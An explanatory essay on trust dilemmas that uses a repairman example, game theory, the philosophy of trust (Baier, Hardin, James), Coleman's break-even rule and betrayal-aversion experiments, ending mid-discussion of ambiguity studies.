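# Trust as a double-edged sword: how relying on a partner, human or machine, makes cooperation possible and opens the way to being cheated

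## What a trust dilemma is

Trusting someone, in the sense that matters for cooperation, means handing over money, labour or control before knowing whether they will do their part. A trust dilemma is a situation in which this benefits both sides if the other person does their part, but leaves the person who trusted them worse off if they cheat. Lending and buying from a stranger by post are both examples. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study trust dilemmas with small games that reduce the situation to two moves.

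In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume described two neighbours who grow corn. One field is ripe today, the other will be ripe tomorrow, and both men would profit from harvesting both fields together. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow would have to help first. He has no special kindness for his neighbour and knows that his neighbour has none for him, so he expects no help in return once the neighbour's corn is in, and he stays at home. The next day the neighbour does the same, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits Hume with a careful analysis of the problem long before game theory existed. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, finds an older version in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651).

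The farmers have a problem because the two halves of their bargain fall on different days, not because either is wicked or confused. Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle, in *Trust Among Strangers*, point to the same time lag between promise and delivery in markets and in elections, where a citizen votes first and the representative may or may not deliver afterwards.

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, identifies what such cases have in common. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a London banker late on a Friday because an Amsterdam shipyard was holding his ship until someone paid £200,000. The banker arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or any other paperwork. Coleman draws four points from this and similar stories. Placing trust is an action with consequences, not just a feeling of confidence. It puts resources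 at someone else's disposal. It lets that person do something otherwise impossible, in this case get the ship back to sea. And it leaves the one who trusts better off than before if the other person proves trustworthy, and worse off if not. Coleman also tells of a farmer who baled a stranger's hay just before the rain and asked only for the cost of the gasoline, apparently counting on help some other day, and Hume's farmers could have saved their corn the same way.

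The person who goes first is the truster. The other is the partner, whom most of the literature calls the trustee.

### Ann and Ben

Ann needs a repair that is worth $160 to her. It would cost Ben $60 to do it, and he wants $100 in advance. If she pays and he does the work, she gains $60 and he gains $40. If he keeps the money and does nothing, she loses $100 and he gains $100. If they make no deal, neither gains nor loses anything.

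```
Ann --- no deal ------------------------------> Ann    0, Ben   0
  |
  +---- pays $100 ---> Ben --- does repair ---> Ann  +60, Ben +40
                        |
                        +----- keeps money ---> Ann -100, Ben +100
```

This is a trust game. Ann's exposure is $100, the amount she loses if Ben cheats, compared with not dealing with him at all. Ben's temptation is $60, the extra amount he gets by cheating instead of keeping his word. The repair is worth $160 and costs $60, so it creates $100 of value for the two of them together. Cheating only transfers Ann's money to Ben, without creating any value.

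It matters that Ben also gains from an honest deal. If the repair cost him $120, keeping his word would leave him $20 worse off than if he had never met Ann. She would then be trying to gain at his expense by paying in advance. Sugden calls this kind of game the Confidence Game, and argues that a partner who cooperates in it shows that he is open to a confidence trick, not that he is trustworthy.

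Game theorists solve the trust game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Once Ann has paid, Ben can have 100 by keeping the money or 40 by doing the repair, so if he cares only about his own payoff he keeps the money. If Ann can foresee this, she is choosing between losing 100 by paying and getting 0 by not paying, so she doesn't pay. Both end up with nothing, although both would have preferred that Ann pay and Ben do the repair.

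The argument assumes very little about Ben, who only has to compare two sums and needs to know nothing about Ann. Ann, however, has to know that Ben will take the larger sum. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the payoffs are amounts of money, and people sometimes pass up money because they gave their word or would feel ashamed. Game theorists have traditionally included such motives in the payoffs, but then Ann no longer knows Ben's payoffs. Sugden instead treats payoffs as measures of each player's own interests and leaves open whether a player will act against them. If Ann and Ben's dollars are read this way, Ann knows that Ben's temptation is $60 but still has to find out whether he will give in to it.

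The temptation also hurts Ben, at least before Ann has decided. If he could commit to resisting it, she would pay, and he would be $40 better off. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes this point with a smaller game. A truster can send 3 euros to a partner, who receives double that amount and chooses how much of the 6 euros to return. If both players are selfish, the truster sends nothing and keeps the 3 euros, and the partner gets nothing. If the partner could commit to returning 4 euros, the truster would end with 4 and the partner with 2.

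### The investment game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, turned the problem into a laboratory experiment that economists now call the investment game. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first mover decides how much of the $10, if any, to pass to the second mover, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second mover sees the tripled amount and decides how much to send back and how much to keep, which ends the game.

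EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, describes what happens when the first mover passes all $10. The amount triples to $30, so the second mover, who also started with $10, now holds $40. If the second mover returns between $10 and $30, neither player is worse off than at the start. But a purely self-interested second mover returns nothing, and a first mover who expects this passes nothing. Both players then end with $10, for a total of $20 instead of the $40 they could have shared.

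The design rules out the usual reasons for a first mover to pass money. The players meet only once, so nobody can build a reputation. They cannot sign a contract or threaten punishment. According to EconPort's page on *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, the procedure was also double-blind, which kept every decision anonymous. Most first movers still passed something, so they must have had another reason, whether they expected strangers to reciprocate or were simply generous.

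Ann can't pay Ben a third of the price and get a third of a repair, so her problem is closer to the all-or-nothing version in *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025). Each player has 100 dirham, and the truster sends all of it or none. If the truster sends it, the experimenter quadruples it, and the partner, who now has 500, either splits the money equally or keeps it all. Krueger and colleagues point out that a single game between strangers who cannot talk leaves out repeated dealings and promises, which are part of much of ordinary life. Ann may well have both. The game is still useful because it shows her position without them, and so what each would have to accomplish.

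### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Writers on cooperation often use one of two other games, each of which differs from the trust game in a way that would change one's advice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor questions two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. To compare this with Ann and Ben's exchange, suppose Ann instead posts the money on the same day Ben does the repair, and neither can see what the other has done until it is too late to change course.

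| | Ben does the repair | Ben does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pays** | Ann 60, Ben 40 | Ann −100, Ben 100 |
| **Ann does not pay** | Ann 160, Ben −60 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

Now Ann is also tempted to cheat, because she might get a $160 repair for nothing. She does better by not paying whether Ben does the work ($160 against $60) or not ($0 against −$100). Likewise, Ben does better by not doing the work, whether or not Ann pays. Each can work out the selfish choice without considering the other's character.

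When Ann pays in advance, she gives up her chance to cheat, but Ben keeps his. Bicchieri and colleagues therefore describe the trust game as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma in which only the truster bears the risk. When she moves first, Ann also no longer has a choice that is best whatever Ben does. Paying is her better choice only if Ben will keep his side of the deal, so she now benefits from learning about him, which she did not in the simultaneous game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "trust" fits only Ann's side of the exchange. Ben's cooperation is better described as fair or trustworthy.

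In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, neither hunter is tempted to cheat a partner who cooperates. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In a typical version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. If I am sure that you will hunt stag, I do best by hunting stag too. Only doubt can keep us from cooperating, and it often does. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so goes after the hare.

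The difficulty disappears, however, if one hunter visibly goes first. The second hunter sees that the first has gone for the stag and has every reason to follow, and the first can foresee this. Neither of Hume's farmers, by contrast, dares to go first. So a person who can't get a partner to cooperate should ask whether the partner would gain by cheating. Reassurance or a visible first step may be enough if the partner would not gain, but otherwise a first step alone only gives the partner the opportunity to cheat. The name "trust game" doesn't show which kind of problem it is, since some writers use it for the stag hunt as well.

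### Trust, cooperation and reliance

Trust is something the truster does, while cooperation takes both parties. If Ann pays and Ben disappears, she has trusted him, but they have not cooperated. People can also cooperate with little trust. Sugden changes one number in his trust game so that the partner loses by cheating, and calls the result the Market Game. For example, a baker hands over a loaf before the customer has paid. The customer could run, but would save only the price of a loaf, might get caught, and would probably have to buy bread elsewhere from then on. Paying is in the customer's own interest, so the baker hardly needs to trust them.

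*The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) describes a puzzle about this. If Ann goes ahead because incentives make Ben keep his word, she is no longer open to exploitation, and it becomes unclear whether she is trusting him at all. The puzzle is partly about words, and with $100 at stake Ann should welcome the incentives whether or not the result is called trust. But it also matters in practice, because even a long run of honest deals under strong incentives gives her little evidence of what Ben would do without them.

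Reliance is broader than trust. People rely on chairs and alarm clocks, and if the clock fails they may be disappointed, even badly disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier says it is counting on the other person's goodwill. Katherine Hawley rejects this and says it is counting on the other person to meet a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. I may come to rely on the leftovers, but if there are none one day, I can't say I was betrayed unless the colleague had led me to believe we would eat together. A third group of philosophers sees no need for an extra factor and takes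 trust to be the judgment that the risk of relying on someone is low.

The third view is mostly enough for deciding whether to pay Ben. Ann loses the same $100 whether he is a cheat or is honest but hopeless at repairs, and she has to allow for both. But the difference between a partner and a clock affects what counts as evidence. A clock that has rung on a thousand mornings has no motive to stay silent on the morning of an important flight, while Ben may do ten small jobs honestly and cheat on the eleventh because it is large enough to be worth cheating on. It is harder to say whether a piece of software is more like the clock or more like Ben.

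The steps below are for anyone who, like Ann, must decide whether to go first, how much to risk and how closely to check afterwards. They are also for people who must judge someone else's decision to trust, such as a manager asking whether an employee was right to pay a supplier in advance.

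## Why the gain and the exposure come together

Before Ann asks whether Ben is honest, she should list what he will control once she has paid him. For each item, she needs to know what he could take or spoil, how much he would gain by it, and what would stop him. Evans and Krueger (2023), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, describe the same order, in which a truster has to identify the possible outcomes and then estimate how likely they are. They also separate the truster's risk from the partner's temptation. The two can differ greatly in size, since Ben might gain almost nothing from carelessness that badly harms Ann.

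In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier starts from the fact that people cannot look after everything they value by themselves. They need help with their health, their children and their property, and anyone close enough to help with these things can also harm them. Suppose Ann wants Ben to repair her boiler. He has to take it apart to fix it, which also gives him the chance to ruin it. Baier therefore asks both whom a person trusts and what she puts in their care. Ann is trusting Ben with her boiler as well as her $100.

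### Where exposure comes from

The $100 is at risk because Ann pays before Ben works. If she paid afterwards, Ben would risk the $60 he spends on the job, and Ann would be tempted to keep her $100 after getting a $160 repair. Reversing the order only shifts the exposure from Ann to Ben, which may still be sensible if Ann is easier to hold to her word.

Other exposure remains after the job is done. Ann can tell that the boiler runs, but not whether Ben fitted a new valve or wiped down the old one. James describes the same difficulty between employers and workers. The result depends on a worker's effort, which the employer can't easily see, but also on luck and on what other workers do, so a poor result doesn't prove that anyone slacked. Even if the employer does see how hard someone worked, a court can act only on what it can verify. Baier regards hidden harm as the special danger of trust,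 because a partner can pass off ill will as an honest mistake. If the deception works, he keeps the truster's confidence and can do harm again.

A written contract covers only what its writers thought of. Baier trusts the plumber from the drainage authority not to plant explosives in her basement, but she would never think to put this in a contract. She also couldn't list the methods he may use to clear the drain, because she would have to be a competent plumber herself to do that.

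But she also called a plumber because she wants someone who will decide what to do when he sees the pipes. Baier calls this freedom the partner's discretionary power. Even a child who takes a letter to the corner needs some of it, because if the mailbox is sealed, he should bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. Baier adapts a line from Hume to say that the benefit comes with a risk: "'Tis impossible to separate the chance of good from the risk of ill." She recalls that the mailmen in some Greek villages and small Austrian towns read her mail and told her the news as they handed it over. Their curiosity could have led to blackmail, but it also meant that they knew when she had moved and brought her mail to the new address without instructions.

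A partner's discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded hers, even if she meant well. But the more a partner is allowed to decide, the harder it is to tell afterwards whether he betrayed the trust or just made a bad choice.

Baier's argument applies better to Ben's judgment than to his control of the money. He needs to be free to choose the method to do a good repair, but Ann gains nothing from his freedom to disappear with $100. At most he needs some of the money for parts. So Ann can go through the list of powers and withhold those the job doesn't require without making the repair any worse.

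### What would stop Ben

Ben's temptation is $60, so a penalty that is certain to follow and costs him more than that would remove it. With a penalty of $70, for example, cheating would leave him only $30, against $40 for honest work. If the penalty is uncertain, he has to weigh its average cost, which is the amount multiplied by the chance that he really pays it:

```
penalty x chance of enforcement > temptation
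   $100 x p                     > $60
          p                     > 60%
```

A $100 penalty therefore works only if Ben would pay it more than 60% of the time. That is hard to achieve, because Ann must both notice the cheating and prove it. If she would notice it in 80% of cases and could prove it in 70% of those, Ben would pay in 56% of cases. The average penalty would be $56, so he would still be $4 better off cheating. This calculation also assumes that he cares only about money and judges the odds correctly.

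Ann must also be willing to enforce the penalty. James points out that once the partner has cheated, the truster may have no reason to enforce it, and a partner who knows this can exploit it. If it would cost Ann $120 in fees and lost wages to pursue Ben for $100, he has little to fear. Neighbours could punish him by refusing to deal with him, but they would lose something too, and each would prefer that the others did it.

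At these prices, Ann can't profitably pay Ben a bonus for not cheating. In James's model, the bonus has to be larger than what the trusted person would gain by cheating, and the truster must still come out ahead after paying it. Ann would have to add more than $60 to the price, but she gains only $60 from the deal. The prospect of more work from Ann might do better, since Ben would lose it by cheating.

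### If incentives guarantee good faith

James sorts the remedies economists propose into four groups: changing the partner's preferences, writing an enforceable contract, relying on social pressure and repeating the dealings. All four give the partner a reason not to cheat. But James argues that if incentives guarantee that Ben will do the repair, Ann is no longer vulnerable and so is not trusting him. He calls this kind of confidence "trust as prudence". The alternative is "trust as hope", where the truster goes ahead even though the partner still stands to gain by cheating. James holds that this cannot be rationally justified, so trust seems to be either irrational or not really trust.

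He cites some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. In experiments that Craig Parks and Lorne Hulbert published in 1995, trusting people cooperated more than distrustful people when others could exploit them, but both groups cooperated equally often when there was no such danger.

Still, much depends on how complete the guarantee is. If Ben faces a $100 fine that the authorities enforce 70% of the time, he can expect only $30 from cheating, against $40 from honest work. But he may be desperate for cash this week, or sure that nobody will catch him, and if he cheats anyway, Ann still loses $100. The fine makes cheating less likely without reducing what she stands to lose. Insurance reduces the possible loss without making cheating less likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who buys extra cover before lending a teenager the car. The parent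 will lose less if there is a crash, but is still trusting the teenager to drive properly. The paradox holds only when a guarantee removes both the possible loss and the partner's freedom to cause it, and few real arrangements do that.

In the first of his four remedies, James counts guilt and shame as changes in preferences, and so as incentives. This has the odd implication that if Ben would be too ashamed to cheat, his honesty makes it impossible for Ann to trust him. The paradox is more convincing if it covers only external rewards and penalties.

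The political theorist Russell Hardin holds that trust is compatible with incentives. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue. That gives you your own reasons to take my interests into account, and in this sense your interests "encapsulate" mine. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, explains that the partner may also do so because he identifies closely with the truster, as a mother does with her child. The definition excludes someone who acts purely because it is the right thing to do. On this view, if Ben looks after Ann's boiler because he wants her business next winter, she can trust him because of that incentive. But according to *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume he edited, Hardin argues that it makes no sense to speak of trust when I am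 holding a gun to your head, even though I know you have an overwhelming interest in obeying. He and James therefore agree about the gun but disagree about the milder incentives that most people rely on.

On Hardin's account, Ann can judge Ben by whether he wants anything more from her, but she can't tell from this how far his concern extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has taken on enough of their interests to stop them leaving, but this hardly makes him trustworthy. The same problem arises in ordinary business. A repairman who wants Ann to call again has good reason to take care over anything she would notice, but his incentive is weakest where she cannot check, such as in replacing a valve she will never see.

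Another reply to James is that incentives move trust to whoever enforces them. Even where cooperation rests on force, Baier remarks, people must at least trust "the overseer with his whip" to do his part. If Ann pays Ben because she could take him to court, she is relying on the court to be competent and honest. That is often safer than relying on Ben, since a judge has nothing to gain from Ben's keeping the $100. James could accept this and still say that Ann doesn't trust Ben. But Ann now depends on the enforcer too, so she should ask what the enforcer controls and what would keep the enforcer honest.

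Baier takes a middle position. She thinks it can be reasonable to trust a partner who has some hostile motives, as long as his better ones are likely to prevail, and fear of discovery may help them prevail. If only fear keeps the partner in line, reliance on a threat has replaced trust. A sensible truster will then leave him almost no discretion, because he could use it to hide the harm he does. This seems right, and calculations of penalties leave out the resulting loss. If only the threat of a fine restrains Ben, Ann can use him only for work that she can specify and inspect, which removes most of the reason for hiring an expert.

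### Is good faith a favour repaid?

People sometimes keep faith when no penalty threatens them. A natural explanation is that Ben is repaying Ann for the good turn she did him by trusting him. Isoni and Sugden (2018) argue in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* that this explanation fails when the truster is confident. Their "Paradox of Trust" is a different problem from James's, despite the name.

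The economist Matthew Rabin proposed the best-known theory of repaid kindness in 1993. In his model, people like to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not. Rabin measures Ann's kindness to Ben by the options she believes she has, given what she expects him to do. She is kind if she gives him more than the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given him. Rabin excludes from this range any option that would be worse for one of them and no better for the other, because avoiding such an option should not count as kindness.

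Suppose Ann is certain that Ben will do the repair. As she sees it, she can pay, which gives her $60 and Ben $40, or not pay, which gives them both nothing. Paying is better for both, so she gives up nothing for his sake, and in Rabin's terms her payment is neither kind nor unkind. Ben has no kindness to return, so he does what is best for himself and keeps the money without doing the repair. If self-interest and returning kindness were the only motives, a truster who was certain of her partner's good faith would always be wrong.

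Isoni and Sugden argue that exposing herself to a loss does not make Ann kind, because in her own mind the chance of that loss is zero. If she would have paid even while expecting Ben to keep the money, she was being generous rather than relying on him.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, defend the idea of repaid kindness by measuring kindness differently. They leave out an option only if it would be wasteful whatever the partner did. They therefore include not paying, because it would have saved Ann $100 if Ben had cheated. This means Ann could have given Ben either nothing or $40. By paying, she gives him $20 more than the $20 midpoint, so he has some kindness to repay after all.

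Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also find Rabin's measure implausible in itself. In their example, a firm that pays a high wage counts as kind if it thinks the chance of extra effort in return is 50% or less. Above 50%, the firm expects to profit, and its kindness suddenly drops to zero. They add that we don't consider our friends unkind just because they enjoy our company. Isoni and Sugden had found a flaw in an earlier version of the measure, under which the same act was rated differently in two games because of an option the partner had no reason to use. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accept the criticism and correct the flaw by slightly changing the definition. The theory of repaid kindness therefore survives, provided one agrees that an act can be kind when the person doing it is sure to profit. They acknowledge that they settle this question by introspection.

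Isoni and Sugden prefer an explanation without kindness. They propose "reciprocal cooperation", a willingness to do one's part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, as long as the others do theirs. In their example, two players decide in turn whether to put two units into a common fund, which pays each of them 0.75 for every unit contributed. If both contribute, each ends one unit ahead. If only the first contributes, the first loses half a unit and the second gains one and a half. The second player would do better by holding back, but contributes because the arrangement as a whole benefits both and the first has already contributed. Collins, in *The Paradox of Trust*, quotes a later book in which Sugden applies the same idea to trust. Only the truster's act is in her own interest, but she and her partner can both see themselves as taking part in one scheme.

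This is closer to how people usually think about a deal. Ben would be surprised to hear that Ann was doing him a kindness by hiring him, and he doesn't fix her boiler to thank her. But the evidence is inconclusive. Isoni and Sugden cite an experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in which people were more likely to give up money for the other player after that player had trusted them than when they faced the same choice without any earlier move. This counts against plain generosity as the whole explanation, but reciprocal cooperation, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's version of kindness, or guilt at disappointing someone could each explain it. Ann also can't use the proposal to tell whether someone who resists a temptation of $60 would resist one of $6,000, because in the model that Isoni and Sugden adapt, people treat doing their part as an obligation and pursue their own interests only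 within it.

The two explanations suggest different behaviour for a truster. If Ben repays kindness, Ann might be wise to hide how much she expects to gain. If he does his part in shared projects, she can be open about her profit, but she must make sure that he makes one too. Bargaining him down from $100 to $60 would raise her gain to $100 but leave him no profit from honest work. He would then have no shared benefit to protect, and his temptation to cheat would still be $60.

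### Exposures missing from the list

The arithmetic so far has assumed that $100 is all Ann can lose. This is usually where the first step goes wrong, because the price is easy to see and everything else that changes hands is not. Baier observes that most people notice a form of trust only after someone has abused it, and that criminals have been better than philosophers at telling the forms apart. A useful exercise is to make the list as a thief would:

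| What Ben controls | What he could do with it | Does the repair require it? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in advance | Keep it | Only the part he spends on materials |
| Work inside the boiler | Leave the old valve in place | Yes |
| A key to the house | Come back later, or copy it | Only if Ann can't be at home |
| Knowledge of when she is away | Use it, or pass it on | Rarely |
| A boiler in pieces | Ask for more money to reassemble it | Yes |

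Access and information can matter more than the payment. Cook summarises a study by the sociologist Carol Heimer of "Jane", an organisation that put women in touch with doctors willing to perform abortions before *Roe v. Wade* (1973), when abortion was illegal. The doctors depended on their patients not to identify them. The women had to trust doctors whose skill they could not judge, and Jane's members risked betrayal by either side. None of them could have gone to court over a broken promise. Jane's members asked the women afterwards how each doctor had treated them, and so learned which doctors were competent.

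Dependence is easier to miss because it may not exist until the work has begun. James mentions investments that are useful only with one particular partner, who can then demand better terms. Suppose Ann's faulty boiler is still worth $300 to her. Ben takes it apart, then says he needs another $200 to finish. The parts are worth nothing to her and a repaired boiler is worth $460, so she will pay if nobody else can put it back together. Ben does the repair, but she ends up $140 worse off than if she had never called him. He gains $200 over the honest price, so even the certainty of a $100 penalty would not have stopped him.

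## Working out how likely good faith has to be

Once Ann knows how much she could lose to Ben, she can work out how likely he must be to keep his word for the deal to be worth making. Suppose she made the same bargain with eight repairmen, and five did the work while three disappeared with the money. The five repairs would gain her $300 and the three thefts would cost her $300, so she would break even. She would come out ahead if more than five in eight were honest.

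### Coleman's rule

Coleman, the sociologist who wrote about the London banker, turned this reasoning into a general rule. Let G be what the truster gains if the partner keeps faith, L her exposure, and q the chance that he keeps faith. Trusting pays on average when the gain, weighted by its chance, is larger than the loss, weighted by its own:

```
       q x G > (1 - q) x L
 q x (G + L) > L
           q > L / (G + L)
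```

The last expression is the break-even probability, q*. For Ann it is 100/160, or 62.5%. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben will do the repair, her expected gain is $44 (0.9 × $60 − 0.1 × $100). At 60% she has an expected loss of $4, so it isn't enough that Ben is more likely than not to do the repair. Her estimate of q has to account for the chance that Ben is incompetent as well as the chance that he is dishonest.

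The break-even probability rises with exposure, quickly at first and then more and more slowly as it approaches 100%. In each of these cases Ann still gains $60 from an honest repair:

| What Ann puts at risk | Exposure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 deposit, with the rest due afterwards | $20 | 25% |
| The full price in advance | $100 | 62.5% |
| The price, and $440 of jewellery in a house to which Ben has the key | $540 | 90% |
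| The price, and $5,840 in cash in the same house | $5,940 | 99% |

In the last case, trusting a repairman makes sense for Ann only if at most one in a hundred is a thief. A repairman may therefore be honest enough to trust with a $100 payment but not nearly honest enough to trust with the key.

Ann has to compare her gain from hiring Ben with her best alternative, which may be better than a cold house. Suppose an established firm would do the job for $140, payable afterwards. That would leave her $20 ahead for certain, so she would gain only $40 more by hiring Ben, provided he keeps his word. If he cheats, she can still call the firm, so she still risks $100. She should hire Ben only if the chance that he'll keep his word is above 100/140, or about 71%.

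Ben's temptation is not in the formula because it affects Ann only by changing q, but it often grows with her exposure. Ben gains more by stealing jewellery than by keeping $100, so the key raises how likely he must be to act honestly for Ann to trust him, and probably makes him less likely to do so. People seem to consider both the break-even probability and their partner's temptation. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which Snijders and Keren varied the payoffs of a trust game, and both factors strongly affected how often people trusted.

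### Ruinous losses and guessed odds

Coleman's rule treats losing $100 as exactly a hundred times as bad as losing $1. That is reasonable if Ann can easily afford the loss, but not if the $100 is her rent. Economists deal with this by replacing dollars with utility, a number for how much each outcome matters to the person. In the version that Bohnet and Zeckhauser use, the required probability is

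```
     U(no deal) - U(partner cheats)
-----------------------------------------
U(partner keeps faith) - U(partner cheats)
```

If utility rises in proportion to money, this is Coleman's rule. Suppose instead, as is common, that every doubling of Ann's wealth matters equally to her. If she has $10,000, she needs Ben to be 62.7% likely to keep faith, almost the same as before. If she has $110, she needs 85%. If the $100 is all she has, she needs certainty. The exact figures depend on the assumption, but the direction is the same for anyone who would miss $100 more when poor than when rich.

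Averages are also misleading when a loss would prevent the truster from making any more deals. Suppose a trader puts her whole capital into one deal after another. Each partner has a 90% chance of keeping faith, which increases her capital by half. If a partner cheats, she loses everything. Coleman's rule requires only a 67% chance of good faith, so every deal looks excellent. After ten deals, the average outcome is about 20 times her starting capital, but that average comes entirely from the 35% chance that she gets through all ten. She would do better to stake less each time than to look for slightly more honest partners.

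A different problem arises if q is little more than a guess. Ann might think that Ben is either a decent tradesman, with a 90% chance of keeping faith, or a doubtful one, with a 40% chance. If she considers these equally likely, her overall estimate is 65%, and paying him gains her $4 on average. If she puts the chance that he is doubtful at 60%, her overall estimate falls to 60%, and paying him loses her $4 on average. Whether she should pay him therefore depends on which weighting she uses, and she has no good grounds for choosing between them.

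In that position the range is more useful than the average. It runs from 40% to 90%, which includes the break-even point of 62.5%, so finding out more about Ben could change what Ann should do. If her range were 70% to 95%, she could pay him without narrowing it. The rule is least useful when the break-even probability is very high, because hardly anyone can estimate such chances well enough. Someone who needs 99% could easily mistake a partner who cheats at random in 2% of his deals for a safe one, since he has a 13% chance of completing a hundred deals in a row honestly.

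Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds an unknown mixture. People tend to prefer a bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although they have no reason to think that the second favours either colour. In experiments for *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018) found that people with stronger ambiguity aversion trust less. Economists disagree about whether this aversion is a mistake. If Ann is averse to ambiguity, she will want her estimate of the chance that Ben acts in good faith to exceed 62.5% by a larger margin when she is guessing than when she has good evidence.

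### Is betrayal worse than bad luck?

The calculation so far counts only the $100 Ann would lose, but most people would mind losing it to theft more than losing it by accident. If the extra distress is as bad for Ann as losing another c dollars, her break-even probability becomes (L + c)/(G + L + c). If c is $80, she breaks even when Ben is 75% likely to keep faith (180/240).

Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested whether people act as if being cheated is worse than just losing the money. A truster could take $10 for certain, in which case the partner also got $10, or let the partner decide. A fair partner gave each of them $15. A partner who cheated kept $22 and left the truster $8. The truster therefore risked $2 to gain $5, so the break-even probability of the partner being fair was 2/7, or about 29%.

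The experimenters asked each truster for a minimum acceptable probability, the smallest chance of meeting a fair partner at which she would take the risk. They then compared each answer with the true share of fair partners, which was 9 out of 31. Anyone whose minimum was higher got the $10, and the others had to accept whatever their partner had chosen. The answer could not change the odds, so a truster who exaggerated could only miss a chance she would have wanted to take.

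For comparison, 25 other people faced a plain gamble for the same amounts, $15 or $8, decided by a marble drawn from an urn. Another 29 pairs played what Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the risky dictator game. A marble again decided the outcome, but a second person, who made no decision, received what the partner would have received in the trust game, $15 or $22. This game differs from the trust game only in whether chance or a person decides the outcome. Comparing the two gambles shows whether people care what the other person gets.

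On average, people required a 37% chance of the good outcome in the plain gamble and 32% in the risky dictator game, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the trust game they required 54%. People apparently cared little about how much money the other person received, but they required much better odds when that person, rather than chance, decided the outcome.

A later formula by the same researchers and two colleagues converts this gap into a rough cost of betrayal. If one treats the averages as a single person's answers, betrayal is as bad as losing about another $3.35, in a game where the partner could take only $2. If the cost grew in proportion to the stakes, it would be about $77 for Ann and would raise her break-even probability from 62.5% to about 75%. But nothing in the experiment shows that the cost grows with the stakes, and someone might be just as indignant about a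 stolen $2 as about a stolen $100.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered several explanations other than betrayal. People might dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, putting the stranger in an awkward position, or profiting from someone's kindness. The minimum probabilities alone can't rule these out. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had taken a generous wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

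In a second study, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the experiment in five more countries, bringing the total to 833 participants. They scaled the payments to the hourly wage of a student research assistant in each country. The average minimum probabilities were as follows:

| Country | Trust game | Risky dictator game | Plain gamble | Partners who were fair |
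|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 59% | 32% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 37% | 29% |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 48% | 28% |
| China | 58% | 49% | 40% | 29% |
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 47% | 35% |

In every country, people required better odds to trust a partner than to gamble in the risky dictator game, by 15 percentage points overall. The gap was 25 points in Oman and 8 in Brazil, and it was not statistically significant in Brazil or China. Some groups had as few as 21 people, so this doesn't show that Brazilians and Chinese are indifferent to betrayal. Aversion to betrayal is also only part of the reason people hold back. Even in the risky dictator game, the average requirement in most countries was far above 29%, so ordinary caution about risk accounts for much of the difference between Coleman's rule and what people do.

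Bohnet and colleagues conclude that political leaders would rather run a 1% risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8% risk of being killed by a subordinate, but their evidence comes from students deciding about a few dollars. Their experiment also measures only the net effect, which is the fear of betrayal minus any pleasure people take in having their trust rewarded.

### Does betrayal aversion exist?

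Bohnet and colleagues argue that a truster's minimum probability should not depend on how many partners she expects to be fair, because someone who would accept a 40% chance but not a 39% chance can say so without knowing the real figure. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that this is true only of people who consider each possible figure separately, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. The participants named their minimum before learning the real share of fair partners. If they treated the decision as a single bet with unknown odds, their guesses about the partners and their feelings about ambiguity could both have affected their answers. Li and colleagues construct numerical examples in which this produces the pattern that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found, even though nobody in them minds betrayal.

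Li and colleagues then measured attitudes to unknown odds directly, with 248 students in Rotterdam. One group bet on which of three letters was on a hidden card. Another bet on which of three snacks a fellow student would choose, which involved uncertainty about a person but no possibility of betrayal. The last group bet on how a partner in a trust game would divide money, with three options, one of which was selfish. For each event and each pair of events, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that a student considered just as good as a €15 bet on the event or pair. By combining the six answers, they could separate a student's dislike of unknown odds from her beliefs about what would happen.

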